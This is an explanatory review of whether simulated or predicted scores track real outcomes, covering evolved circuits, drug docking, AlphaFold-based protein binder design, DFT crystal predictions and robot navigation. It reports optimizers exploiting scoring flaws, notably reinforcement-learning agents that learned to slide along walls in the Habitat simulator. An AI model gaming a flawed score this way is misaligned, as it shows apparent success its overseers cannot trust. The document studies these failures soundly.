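Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex described the best-known case in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996). He used 100 cells in one corner of a reconfigurable chip. The circuit had to distinguish a 1-kilohertz tone from a 10-kilohertz tone by producing a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other. Each cell switches within nanoseconds, while one cycle of the slower tone lasts a million nanoseconds, so a human designer would normally want a clock or external components to measure time. Thompson gave the circuit no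 clock. He tested 50 circuits per generation on the chip itself, and after a few thousand generations one of them succeeded.

Some of the cells that Thompson's circuit needed had no wired path to its output. The circuit got worse when he held those cells at a fixed value, so they must have influenced the other cells through some physical effect that doesn't appear in a wiring diagram. The circuit also performed worse in another part of the same chip, and it worked reliably only over a range of about 10 degrees Celsius, the range of temperatures during the experiment.

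In *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors* (2002), Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described evolving an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal by itself, from transistors on a board with programmable connections. One successful circuit didn't oscillate. It used the board's metal tracks as an antenna, picked up a signal from a nearby computer and amplified it. Without that computer nearby, it would have produced nothing useful.

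Neither circuit could have appeared in an ordinary circuit simulator, which doesn't model stray coupling between unconnected cells or the presence of a nearby computer. The scores correctly measured what each circuit did on one chip or in one room, but an engineer wants a circuit that works on any chip in any room. Thompson later tested candidates on several chips at different temperatures, the physical equivalent of simulating fabrication corners, and obtained a circuit much less sensitive to such differences.

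## Can simulated binding scores pick good drugs and proteins?

Most drugs work by binding to a protein, called the target, so chemists look for molecules that bind it tightly. Physicists know the equations for a molecule, a protein and the water around them, but nobody can solve them accurately for billions of molecules. Programs that rank drug candidates therefore rely on fast formulas or neural networks. Their errors are much larger than those of antenna simulators, which can solve Maxwell's equations in a reasonable amount of computing time.

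Real performance is usually measured by the dissociation constant $K$, the concentration at which the molecule occupies half of the target's copies. A smaller $K$ means tighter binding. The corresponding binding energy is $\Delta G = RT \ln K$, where $RT$ is about 0.59 kilocalories per mole at room temperature. An error of only 1.4 kilocalories per mole in $\Delta G$ therefore changes the predicted $K$ by a factor of ten.

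### How docking scores a molecule

A docking program takes the three-dimensional structure of a protein, places a molecule in one of its pockets in many different ways, and reports the best score it finds. Lyu, Irwin and Shoichet (2023), in *Modeling the expansion of virtual screening libraries*, used a program called DOCK3.8. For one target, the σ2 receptor, it tried each molecule in about 3,400 orientations and 235 shapes. In simplified form, the score of one placement is

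$$S = \sum_k \big[\,q_k\,\phi(x_k) + w_k(x_k)\,\big] + D.$$

The sum runs over the atoms of the molecule. Atom $k$ has an electric charge $q_k$ and sits at $x_k$, where the protein's electric potential is $\phi$. The term $w_k$ covers the weak attraction between nearby atoms and the strong repulsion between overlapping ones. $D$ is the energy needed to strip water from the molecule so that it can enter the pocket. A more negative score is better. The program calculates the protein's contributions on a grid beforehand, so it only looks up values for each atom.

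The σ2 screen covered 1.3 billion molecules in 740,030 hours of computing, or about two seconds per molecule. *Virtual Screening in Search for a Chemical Probe for Angiotensin-Converting Enzyme 2* explains that calculations this fast can't include the detail needed for chemical accuracy. Docking usually holds the protein rigid, although real pockets flex. It averages over the water instead of modeling individual water molecules, and it ignores most of the freedom of movement that a molecule loses when it binds. It may also apply little or no penalty for bending the molecule into a strained shape.

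Docking scores aren't realistic energies either, so they are useful only for ranking. In a 2026 screen described below, a molecule needed a score of −83.13 kilocalories per mole or better to count as promising. Taken literally, that score would mean a $K$ of about $10^{-61}$ moles per liter. The best molecule from that screen had a measured value of 220 nanomolar, which corresponds to about −9 kilocalories per mole.

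### Libraries of a billion molecules

Chemical suppliers now offer "make-on-demand" libraries, lists of molecules that nobody has made but that the supplier could probably synthesize. Lyu and colleagues report that the number of readily available molecules grew from 3.5 million in 2016 to more than 29 billion.

To see how this growth affects the scores, they docked between 344 million and 1.7 billion molecules against each of three receptors, then drew random subsets of different sizes. The scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved steadily with each tenfold increase in subset size. The best score improved faster than the rest, but the molecules with those scores didn't fit the receptor especially well. They scored well because of flaws in the scoring formula.

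The scoring errors differed between targets. For the dopamine D4 receptor, the artifacts were mostly strained molecules. For σ2, some had too small a penalty for losing water, and others had wrong atomic charges or were the wrong tautomer. Tautomers are forms of a molecule that differ in the position of a hydrogen atom, and the wrong form can make a hydrogen bond in the simulation that the real molecule would rarely make. Over 98 percent of the top 100 molecules in the σ2 screen were wrong tautomers, but such artifacts almost disappeared beyond the top 100,000.

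Lyu and colleagues give an example in which one molecule in 100,000 is an artifact that wrongly scores well, the same rate as the bracket bug. If chemists test the top 100 molecules, these artifacts take up at most ten places for a library of a million, but they can fill all 100 for a library of a billion. Before a large screen, chemists usually check that the program ranks known binders above similar molecules that shouldn't bind, but errors this rare seldom appear in that check.

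One remedy is to test molecules from further down the list as well as from the top. In a statistical model, Lyu and colleagues picked 20 molecules from each of five ranges, from the top 100 down to ranks 100,001 to a million. For large libraries, this cut the share of artifacts among the 100 picks from 100 percent to 25–50 percent. It works because the top million of a billion molecules may have nearly equal scores. It doesn't help with ordinary molecules whose scores are moderately too good, since these are spread throughout the list.

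### Rescoring the top of the list

Another remedy is to score the best molecules again with a method that has different weaknesses. Practical Fragments' *Catching virtual cheaters* (2024) describes a test of this by Brian Shoichet's group at the University of California, San Francisco, and collaborators. They rescored more than 1,400 molecules that the group had already made and tested against AmpC, an enzyme that protects bacteria from penicillin-like antibiotics. For this they used FACTS, a fast method that treats the effect of water differently. Most of the true hits clustered together on a plot of the original scores against the new ones. Of the 268 molecules outside the cluster, 262 showed no activity even at 200 micromolar.

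The group then chose 128 untested molecules with excellent docking scores. The second score, FACTS, flagged 39 of them as suspicious. None of those 39 inhibited the enzyme at 200 micromolar, while 51 of the other 89 did.

How well rescoring works depends on the second method. GBMV, a slower way of modeling water, caught at most 24 of the 39 and wrongly flagged nine real inhibitors. A simulation of the binding energy that takes much more computation caught 37 without flagging any confirmed inhibitor. Rescoring can also lose good molecules. In nine earlier screens against other targets, FACTS flagged between 7 and 19 percent of the top scorers, and in three of those screens, one of the flagged molecules was potent.

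### Hit rates so far

If artifacts fill the top of the list, larger libraries should eventually have lower hit rates in the laboratory. With AmpC, where chemists take precautions against artifacts, hit rates have so far risen with library size. *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP* (Mailhot, Holland and colleagues, 2026) reports hit rates of 2 percent for a library of 99 million molecules, 25 percent for 1.7 billion and 37 percent for 13.2 billion.

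These percentages depend on how strongly a molecule must inhibit the enzyme to count as a hit. With a looser limit of 400 micromolar, 106 of the 241 molecules from the largest library were active, or 44 percent. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compared the two smaller screens and found that the hit rate only doubled. The smallest screen tested 44 molecules, so a 2 percent hit rate is one hit. The same paper sampled from 1,521 tested molecules and found that hit rates stabilized only after several hundred tests.

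The researchers also knew that AmpC binds almost exclusively negatively charged molecules, so they docked only the 360 million such molecules in the largest library. In the screen of 1.7 billion molecules, over 96 percent of a top-scoring group of 727 were negatively charged, and most of the others were artifacts. Chemists may have no such rule for an unfamiliar target. Mailhot and colleagues say that in three earlier screens the hit rate was highest at about the top one in 100,000, and that in their experience artifacts start to appear among molecules ranked above the top one in a million.

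Even in a successful screen, the docking score does little to identify the single best molecule. The most potent inhibitor from the screen of 1.7 billion molecules ranked 391st by docking score among those tested.

### Generators that optimize the score

A generator builds new molecules and changes them to raise the score, so it can move toward molecules with wrongly high scores instead of only picking from a list. Its molecules may also be impossible to synthesize.

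Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, tested whether generators exploit a learned score. They split the known data on each target into two halves and trained a classifier on the first half to predict whether a molecule is active. The generator was optimized to raise this classifier's score. They also scored its molecules with two classifiers that gave it no feedback, one trained on the same half with a different random seed and one trained on the other half. As the search went on, the first score rose well above the other two. A gap between the first two classifiers must come from randomness in training, because they were trained on the same data. A gap between the first and third can also come from quirks of the molecules in the first half.

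Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto disputed this explanation in 2022. They found that the classifiers disagreed about high-scoring real molecules before any generator was involved, and that the gap closed when they used better predictive models. Both results are compatible with the optimizer's curse, which applies whether or not a generator made the molecules. The experiments used small classifiers, included no laboratory tests, and predate current generators.

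A network can also predict a molecule's pose (its position and shape in the pocket). Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2024) introduced *PoseBusters*, a program that tests whether a pose is physically plausible. It checks that bond lengths are reasonable, rings that should be flat are flat, the molecule has the right handedness, and its atoms don't overlap each other or the protein. Researchers had usually graded docking networks on how far the predicted atoms lay from their true positions, but a pose can score well on that measure even if two atoms overlap. Buttenschoen and colleagues tested five docking networks, and none outperformed two conventional docking programs once the tests included physical validity and proteins unlike the training data.

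Newer models have reduced the problem. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins together with other molecules, still produced the wrong handedness in 4.4 percent of its predictions on the PoseBusters set, according to the 2024 report on the model. Boltz-2, an open model from 2025, can add physical penalties during prediction to push atoms apart and correct the handedness. But a molecule may not bind even if its predicted pose is physically possible.

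Boltz-2 also predicts binding strength. *Efficient Discovery of Potent AKR1B10 Inhibitors Using Co-folding Model Boltz-2* (September 2026) used it to choose 40 compounds from a library of 50,240, and 70 percent of the 40 inhibited the enzyme AKR1B10. That is an excellent rate for one target, but the library was about 26,000 times smaller than the one in the σ2 screen, so the result doesn't show how Boltz-2 would perform with a billion candidates.

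### AlphaFold as a judge of new proteins

Designers also make binders, new proteins that attach to a target protein. A protein is a chain of amino acids whose sequence determines how it folds. AlphaFold and similar networks, trained on known structures, predict the folded structure from the sequence. To judge a binder, a designer gives the network the sequences of the binder and the target and checks whether it predicts with high confidence that they fit together as intended.

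The confidence comes from the network's estimates of its own errors. For each pair of amino acids $i$ and $j$, AlphaFold reports $P_{ij}$, the error it expects in the position of $j$ if the predicted and true structures are lined up at $i$. A common score, ipAE, averages these errors over pairs with one member in the binder and one in the target. A newer score, ipSAE, uses only pairs whose expected error is below a cutoff $c$. For each $i$ in one protein, it averages over the $n_i$ such partners in the other:

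$$s_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{j:\,P_{ij}<c}\frac{1}{1+(P_{ij}/d_0)^2}.$$

The score in that direction is the largest $s_i$, and the ipSAE_min variant uses the lower of the two directions' scores. The length $d_0$ grows with the number of partners. If $d_0$ is 3 ångströms, a pair with an expected error of 1 ångström contributes 0.9, and a pair with an expected error of 6 ångströms contributes 0.2. Because of the cutoff, a loose tail far from the interface doesn't lower a good binder's score.

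These quantities estimate how accurate the predicted geometry is, and none of them is a binding energy. Designers use them because confidently predicted geometry tends to go with real binding.

The approach was a large improvement on earlier physics-based methods, which generally succeeded with fewer than 1 percent of designs, and for some targets fewer than 0.01 percent, according to *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association*. *Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* (Bennett and colleagues, 2023) reports that using AlphaFold 2 or a similar network as a final filter for such designs raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

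### Optimizing against the judge

AlphaFold can guide the search for new designs as well as filter finished ones. A computer can calculate the gradient of AlphaFold's confidence score with respect to the sequence, then use it to change the sequence in ways that raise the score. A chain of 80 amino acids has about $10^{104}$ possible sequences, almost all of them unlike anything in the training data. Some of these, which machine learning researchers call adversarial inputs, get a high confidence score even though the real chain wouldn't fold.

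Dauparas and colleagues reported in 2022 that most of the proteins they had made using sequences from a search guided by AlphaFold didn't dissolve in water. They kept the predicted shapes but replaced the sequences using ProteinMPNN, a network that proposes sequences for a given backbone (the path of the protein chain through space). Of the 96 new proteins, 73 were soluble, so the shapes were mostly usable and the fault lay largely in the sequences.

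BindCraft, a widely used program, follows the same logic. *ProteinMCP* describes three steps: AlphaFold 2 generates a binder around the target, ProteinMPNN designs a new sequence for the backbone, and AlphaFold 2 predicts the complex again to filter out poor designs. ProteinMPNN never receives the confidence score, so it does not favor sequence features merely because they raised that score. But AlphaFold 2 also does the final check, so a backbone that it wrongly scores highly can still pass. *One-shot design of functional protein binders with BindCraft* (2025) reports experimental success rates between 10 and 100 percent, depending on the target.

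Success rates can vary widely even between sites on one protein. The American Peptide Society's *Binders by Design* describes short peptides designed with BindCraft to bind two sites on the protein WDR5. Six of nine bound at the first site and none bound detectably at the second, although the predicted structures looked similarly good.

Success rates are hard to interpret when the same network guides the search and judges the results. *AlphaDesign* uses AlphaFold both to search for binders and to decide which ones count as successful. Among its designs with 50 amino acids, 39.1 percent succeeded by a standard computational criterion and only 6 percent by a stricter one, though the choice of criterion would not change how those designs perform in the laboratory.

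Using a different structure predictor as the final filter is safer, but the predictors were trained on largely the same known structures, so they probably share some errors. *ProtDBench* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) found that predictors used as verifiers have their own biases and agree only to a limited extent.

### A test on 3,766 binders

Overath and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest test of these scores in *Predicting Experimental Success in De Novo Binder Design*. They collected 3,766 designed binders that laboratories had tested against 15 targets. They then predicted the structure of each binder-target complex again with AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and two versions of AlphaFold 2, and calculated more than 200 features for each design.

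They compared features by average precision. To calculate it, they ranked the designs by score and, for each design that really bound, took the share of designs up to that rank that had bound. They then averaged these shares. If the binders in a list are at ranks 1, 3 and 6, the shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average precision is 0.72. A perfect ranking gets 1, and a random ranking of a long list gets about the share of designs that bind.

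The best single score was ipSAE from AlphaFold 3, with 1.4 times the average precision of ipAE. Adding physical measures, such as how well the two surfaces fit together, improved the predictions. Simple models with a few features worked well across datasets, but performance varied by target.

*Autonomous de novo protein binder design with Claude* (Shanehsazzadeh, 2026) used 3,532 of these designs, against 13 targets, to compare newer predictors. Of these, 391 (11 percent) were binders. AlphaFold 3 had an average precision of 0.55, and a combination of three newer predictors reached 0.66. The 95 percent interval for the improvement was wide, from 0.02 to 0.26, because there were so few targets.

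### What one high score is worth

The same paper reports a large new experiment in which Anthropic's language-model agents designed binders with open-source tools and ranked them mainly by the three-predictor score. Two outside laboratories made and tested the designs without knowing their ranks. Of 1,320 designs against 15 targets, 354 (27 percent) bound. The ranking was clearly useful, but only 49 percent of the designs that the agents ranked first bound.

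The scores were worse at predicting which targets would fail. None of the 90 designs against the bacterial protein MBP bound, and only three of 90 did against the artificial protein BBF-14. The median scores for these two targets were between 0.68 and 0.70, only slightly below the 0.72 for the growth factor VEGF-A, where 54 of 90 designs bound. Among the designs that bound, higher scores were only weakly related to tighter binding, with a rank correlation of 0.16.

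Shanehsazzadeh also scored the tested designs with seven predictors that the agents hadn't used for ranking. Their combined average precision was 0.57, compared with 0.52 for the original three. The original score may have been less precise because all the delivered designs had been selected to score well on it, which left it less able to distinguish between them. But seven predictors may also be better than three.

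The chance that a passing design binds depends on how common binders are among the designs. A-Alpha Bio's *Overconfident*, which uses the company's own measurements, puts the false positive rate of ipSAE above 10 percent and recommends it mainly for ruling designs out. Suppose a filter passes 80 percent of binders and 10 percent of non-binders. If 1 percent of 10,000 designs bind, 80 binders and 990 non-binders pass, so a passing design has a 7.5 percent chance of binding, compared with 1 percent for a random pick. If 27 percent of the designs bind, a passing design has a 75 percent chance. Designers usually don't know which case applies to a new target.

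These predictions don't cover some kinds of failure. The network is given one copy of the binder and one of the target, but a test tube contains vast numbers of both, and binders can stick to each other. In *Evaluating zero-shot prediction of monomeric protein design success*, most designs that failed did so because they didn't remain single molecules.

Laboratory tests can also be wrong. In Shanehsazzadeh's experiment, two laboratories measured the same 1,235 designs, and their results agreed for 89 percent of them. Some apparent binding came from a change in the liquid's optical properties, which the researchers recognized because the same signal appeared with an unrelated protein. For several of the disputed designs, a person had to compare the raw measurements from both laboratories.

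A drug must also do more than bind to its target. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which teams designed binders for CD20, a protein on certain blood cells. The binders were intended for immune cells that should multiply when they encounter CD20. Only 707 of the 12,000 designs, about 6 percent, had a significant effect specific to CD20, and the teams' success rates ranged from 0.6 to 38.4 percent.

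## Were the crystals that AI predicted real and new?

In November 2023, Google DeepMind reported that its neural networks had found 381,000 new stable crystals. On the same day, the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported making 41 new compounds in 17 days. Chemists soon objected that many of the predicted crystals were artificial variants of known ones, and that the A-Lab had made nothing new. The A-Lab's team has since corrected its paper. In November 2026, another group reported that only eight of 34 predicted compounds had formed, even by a generous count.

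In all these projects, the simulator was density functional theory (DFT), which calculates a crystal's energy.

### How density functional theory judges a crystal

A crystal repeats one small group of atoms in every direction. The exact quantum equations for all its electrons are too hard to solve, so density functional theory (DFT) uses the electron density at each point and estimates part of the energy with an approximate formula called a functional. That formula is a major source of model-form error.

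To decide whether a crystal is stable, researchers compare its energy with that of every competing mixture of the same atoms. Suppose the elements A and B form a known compound, AB, whose energy is 400 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom below that of the pure elements. The atoms in a proposed crystal, AB₃, could instead form AB and leftover B, with half the atoms in each, which would average −200 meV per atom. If DFT gives AB₃ an energy of −180, the crystal is 20 meV above the hull, the lowest energy that any mixture of known compounds can reach, and it could lower its energy by breaking up. If DFT gives −230, the crystal counts as stable and becomes part of a new hull.

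A crystal can therefore look stable because the calculated energy of a competing crystal is wrong. The A-Lab tried to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆, an oxide of lanthanum and manganese, but every attempt produced LaMnO₃. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) explains that DFT places LaMnO₃ 120 meV per atom above the hull, although chemists often make it. With a realistic energy for LaMnO₃, La₅Mn₅O₁₆ would no longer count as stable.

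Databases of DFT results also disagree with each other. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, looked up their 34 compounds in three databases. Of the 31 that appeared in more than one, 14 were below the hull in one database and above it in another.

Even a perfectly accurate energy calculation would leave out the effects of temperature. The databases describe crystals at absolute zero, with a definite element at every position. In real crystals, similar elements often share positions at random, which is called disorder. About half the entries in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), a catalog of known crystals, are disordered. Heat favors disorder because randomly mixing equal numbers of two elements lowers their free energy by $kT \ln 2$ per mixed atom, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the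 absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is about 76 meV, more than the margin by which many predicted crystals count as stable.

The energy doesn't show how to make the crystal either. Only 30 percent of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their targets, partly because reactions can stall at an intermediate compound. The lab raised the yield of one phosphate by about 70 percent by switching from a route whose intermediates would release only 8 meV per atom on turning into the target to one whose intermediate would release 77. Conversely, a crystal above the hull can last indefinitely, as diamond does even though graphite has a slightly lower energy.

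### GNoME's 381,000 crystals

*Scaling deep learning for materials discovery* (Merchant, Batzner and colleagues, 2023) describes how DeepMind's system, GNoME, proposed more than a billion candidates by replacing elements in known crystals. A neural network estimated the candidates' energies, DFT was used to calculate the energies of the most promising ones, and the network was trained on the results before the next round. By the end, the network's average error relative to DFT was 11 meV per atom, and more than 80 percent of the crystals it predicted to be stable were also stable according to DFT calculations.

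GNoME's search found 2.2 million crystals below the earlier hull. These crystals also compete with each other, so only 381,000 were on the updated hull that included them all. The new crystals displaced at least 5,000 that older databases had listed as stable, and later searches may displace some of GNoME's.

Merchant and colleagues checked whether the search had exploited errors in the functional. When they recalculated the energies with a more accurate functional, 84 percent of the two- and three-element crystals remained stable, compared with 90 percent for the Materials Project, an older database. GNoME's search therefore seems to have exploited the errors only slightly. They also found that experimenters had independently made 736 of the predicted crystals. This shows that some of the predictions are real, but it doesn't give a success rate, because nobody knows how many others experimenters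 had tried and failed to make.

A better functional can't reveal disorder if the calculation still assigns one specific element to each position. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery?*, found this problem throughout GNoME's database. For example, the entry TbSmSeO₂ has terbium and samarium on separate positions. Their ions have the same charge and nearly the same size, so they would almost certainly mix across those positions, giving the crystal the same structure as the known compound La₂SeO₂.

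Artificial ordering also lowers a crystal's symmetry, and the effect is visible across the 384,870 entries that DeepMind released. The four most common symmetry types, which make up about 34 percent of the entries, all lack a center of symmetry. Among the 24 most common types in known crystals, only one lacks a center of symmetry, and it accounts for about 1 percent of known crystals.

Cheetham and Seshadri also picked ten entries at random and traced all ten to structures already in the ICSD. But if a quarter of the predicted crystals had no known counterpart, a sample this small would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. A known structure with different elements can also be a new compound, though usually a less surprising one.

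They also questioned whether the crystals were useful. More than 18,000 entries contain promethium, actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities, and nobody had shown that any of the crystals had a practical use. Still, they found the overall compositions credible and expected the list to contain some strikingly new compounds. According to Silicon Republic, DeepMind said it stood by "all claims" in the paper.

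### What the A-Lab made

The A-Lab chose targets on the hull or less than 10 meV per atom above it. Robots mixed and heated powders, then measured each product by X-ray diffraction, whose pattern of peaks depends on how the atoms are arranged. Software looked for a combination of crystal structures that would produce the same pattern. The original paper reported 41 successes among 58 targets, and the team made two more with human help.

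Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, analyzed the published patterns again and concluded that none of the 43 products was new. They looked most closely at the 36 samples that, according to the A-Lab, consisted mostly of the target, and found errors in the analysis of 35. Some samples had more than one:

- In 24, there was no evidence of the predicted ordering, and a disordered version was already known.
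- In 18, the calculated pattern fitted the measured one very poorly.
- In eight, the team had fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted.
- Three contained the predicted compound, but the ICSD already listed it.

One of the 36 was Mg₃NiO₄. The predicted crystal, with magnesium and nickel on separate positions, would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, but the measured diffraction pattern has no such peak. Chemists have studied random mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for years. The two mix in any proportion, and the spacing of the atoms falls steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample's spacing was 4.203, about a quarter of the way along, as expected for a random mixture with one nickel atom for every three magnesium atoms.

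For other samples, X-rays can't distinguish the predicted compound from a known one. One predicted compound has tin and antimony on separate positions, but these elements differ by only one electron, so they scatter X-rays almost identically. Leeman and colleagues think the A-Lab made the known disordered version, in which the two elements share positions. It is a relative of the pigment Naples yellow. They worked from digitized graphs and don't claim that their fits are definitive.

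In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues say they meant that the compounds were new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four as inconclusive, which left 36 successes among 57 targets. This count includes partially disordered versions of a target, so a success by the A-Lab's own definition may not be the crystal that was evaluated with DFT.

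A software check could have cast doubt on whether the compounds were new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes an automated search that took a few seconds to find close geometric matches in the ICSD for all 43 compounds.

### MatterGen's one compound

Microsoft's MatterGen generates crystals directly. It starts with randomly placed atoms and gradually rearranges them into a plausible crystal, and researchers can ask for a property such as stiffness. *A generative model for inorganic materials design* (Zeni, Pinsler and colleagues, 2025) counts a crystal as stable if it is no more than 100 meV per atom above the hull. By that standard, 75 percent of a sample of MatterGen's crystals were stable, but only 3 percent were below the hull of the paper's largest reference set. When so many more candidates lie above the hull than below it, errors in the energies will tend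 to move more crystals wrongly below it than wrongly above it, which is another example of the optimizer's curse.

For a physical test, Zeni and colleagues asked for materials with a bulk modulus, or resistance to compression, of 200 gigapascals. They tried to make four candidates and succeeded with one, TaCr₂O₆. DFT had predicted 222 gigapascals and they measured 169, which they described as within 20 percent of the target. The prediction was 53 gigapascals, or 31 percent, above the measured value. But the calculation was for an ordered crystal and the sample was disordered, so we can't tell how much of the error comes from the DFT functional.

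Juelsholt (2026), in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions*, argues that the sample was essentially a compound with equal amounts of tantalum and chromium that chemists first described in 1971. That compound appears in the reference data that MatterGen's developers used to check for novelty. The developers' fit to the X-ray pattern gave the atoms no thermal motion, which is physically impossible and distorts the estimated composition. With realistic motion, Juelsholt found that 43 percent of the metal atoms were tantalum, closer to the known compound's 50 percent than to the predicted 33. The known compound, at 181 gigapascals, is also stiffer than the sample.

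The dispute isn't fully settled. Juelsholt, who did not contact Zeni and colleagues before publishing, based the estimate on an assumption about the X-ray instrument. Nobody had reported the exact composition that MatterGen predicted, and chemists disagree about whether a new ratio of elements in a known mixture is a new material. Zeni and colleagues had included 117,652 disordered crystals in their novelty check to catch such cases, but this compound still passed.

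### Neural potentials

DFT is too slow to evaluate every candidate in a large search, so researchers often screen candidates first with a neural potential, a surrogate trained on DFT calculations to predict a crystal's energy and the force on each atom. Like other surrogates, it can be inaccurate for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data.

*Overcoming systematic softening in universal machine learning interatomic potentials by fine-tuning* (Deng and colleagues, 2024) reports that three widely used potentials all underestimated the energies and forces in surfaces, defects and other high-energy arrangements. The potentials were trained mostly on atoms near their resting positions, and the energy they predict rises too gently as atoms move away from those positions.

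This softening can matter a good deal in searches for battery materials, in which ions have to move easily through a crystal. If DFT gives an energy barrier of 0.5 electronvolts and a softened potential gives 0.4, an ion would appear to cross the barrier about $e^{0.1/0.0257} \approx 50$ times as often at room temperature. An optimizer looking for fast conductors would favor crystals whose barriers the potential underestimates. Much of the softening is systematic, and Deng and colleagues could correct it by training a potential further on a single additional data point.

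Developers compare their potentials on public benchmarks and were still adding models in 2026. In January, Xu (2026) posted one model's data in *Data of TACE-v1-OAM-M for Matbench Discovery*. This benchmark measures how well a model predicts which crystals are stable according to DFT, so a model with a perfect score would still reproduce DFT's errors about real crystals.

### A test of 34 predictions

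Di Gianluca and colleagues tried to make 34 compounds that the databases listed as stable or nearly stable by melting their elements together. Six formed a predicted stable structure, and two formed another ordered structure with the same composition and a slightly higher energy. Of these eight, three were already known and three were entirely new (GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si). The other two were borderline. Chemists had listed the composition of one of them in 1974 without a structure.

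The failures had different causes and need different remedies. For Ti₂Pt₈Ge and Ti₂Pt₈Si, two databases disagree by about 100 meV per atom, so at least one has the wrong energy, and a better calculation could correct it. In Hf₂MoIr, molybdenum and iridium still shared positions after a week at 1,000 °C. DFT may have given the right energy for the ordered crystal, but the crystal that formed was disordered. A better functional alone wouldn't fix this. Researchers would have to calculate the energies of disordered versions at realistic temperatures, which takes far more computation.

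In other cases the problem was the experimental check. Two compounds contain iron and cobalt, which X-rays can barely distinguish. The peaks that would reveal the predicted order are at most 0.04 percent as intense as the strongest peak, so the predicted crystals may have formed undetected. Checks for novelty can fail as well. The Materials Project labeled YSnCu "theoretical" although the ICSD already contained it, and Di Gianluca and colleagues found this only when they later searched the literature.

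Two filters that take little compute would have removed most of the failures. One was a neural network that estimates from the chemical formula alone how likely a compound is to be disordered. None of the 14 compounds with an estimate above 50 percent formed as predicted. The other used a neural potential called MatterSim to check whether a crystal's atoms return to their places after a small push. For eight compounds, every structure below the hull failed this check, and none of the eight formed.

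Eleven compounds had a disorder estimate below 20 percent, passed the MatterSim check and were below the hull in one of the databases. Eight of them formed, and none of the other 23 did. Since these criteria come from the same 34 results, they would probably do less well on new compounds.

Results also vary widely with the chemistry. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe earlier work in which one group made 15 of 16 predicted compounds from a single well-understood family, several of them at least 130 meV per atom below the hull. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides, and none formed.

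## Does a robot's score in simulation predict its score in the world?

A controller is the program that turns a robot's sensor readings into movements. Engineers can check a simulator's scores more thoroughly for controllers than for crystals or chips, because loading another controller onto a robot takes almost no effort and the robot can repeat a task hundreds of times. Several groups have run the same controllers in simulation and in the world to compare their scores.

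### Sliding along walls

Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) tested this question for navigation in *Sim2Real Predictivity*. A small wheeled robot had to reach a given point in a room it had never seen. The team set up three arrangements of cardboard obstacles in a lab, scanned each one in 3D and loaded the scans into Habitat, a simulator used for a public competition in 2019. They trained nine agents by reinforcement learning, entirely in simulation. Each agent then drove five routes in each arrangement, three times per route, both in the lab and in the simulator. This produced 405 real runs, which took about 40 hours in total, and 405 simulated ones.

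With settings close to the competition's, nearly every agent reached its goal in almost every simulated run, but their success rates on the real robot varied widely. One cause was how Habitat handled collisions. When the simulated robot hit a wall at an angle, it slid along the surface. The agents learned to push into obstacles and slide around them, but the real robot stops when its bumper touches something. Habitat also measured each step as a straight line from start to finish, even if the line passed through a wall, so an agent could appear to take a path shorter than the shortest possible one.

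To measure how well simulation predicted reality, the team used what they call the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. It is the ordinary Pearson correlation, calculated across controllers. If controller $i$ has a simulated score $S_i$ and real performance $R_i$, and bars denote averages,

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)(R_i-\bar R)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i-\bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (R_i-\bar R)^2}}.$$

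The correlation coefficient $r$ equals 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and is near 0 if the simulated and real scores have no linear relationship. For success rates, $r$ was only 0.18. For a second score, which also rewards short paths, $r$ was 0.603, and the simulator ranked nine of the 36 pairs of agents in the wrong order.

The team then tried every combination of sliding on or off with 11 levels of random error in the robot's movements. The best combination, with no sliding and no random error, raised $r$ to 0.844 for success and 0.875 for the path score, and reduced the number of reversed pairs to five. Real robots don't move exactly as commanded, so the team suspects its model of the random error was wrong.

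They chose the settings that gave the highest correlation for these nine agents and then reported the correlation for the same agents, so it would probably be somewhat lower for new agents. But there is also a good physical reason to turn sliding off, and *Bi-directional Domain Adaptation for Sim2Real Transfer of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2020) adopted that setting.

Sliding seems to have distorted these agents' simulation scores more than it hurt their real performance. The three agents trained with sliding had an average real path score of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for the six trained without it, although Kadian and colleagues write that agents relying on sliding fail disastrously in the world. The two groups also differed in how much random error they had trained with, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sliding.

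### Ranking errors

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, point out two weaknesses of Pearson correlation. It penalizes a simulator that ranks every controller correctly if the relationship between simulated and real scores isn't linear. And when the controllers perform about equally well, small random differences in the real trials can change the correlation a great deal.

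They therefore added the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV. For each controller, they take the largest difference in real success rate between it and any controller that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to it. MMRV is the average of these differences over all controllers, so 0 is a perfect score.

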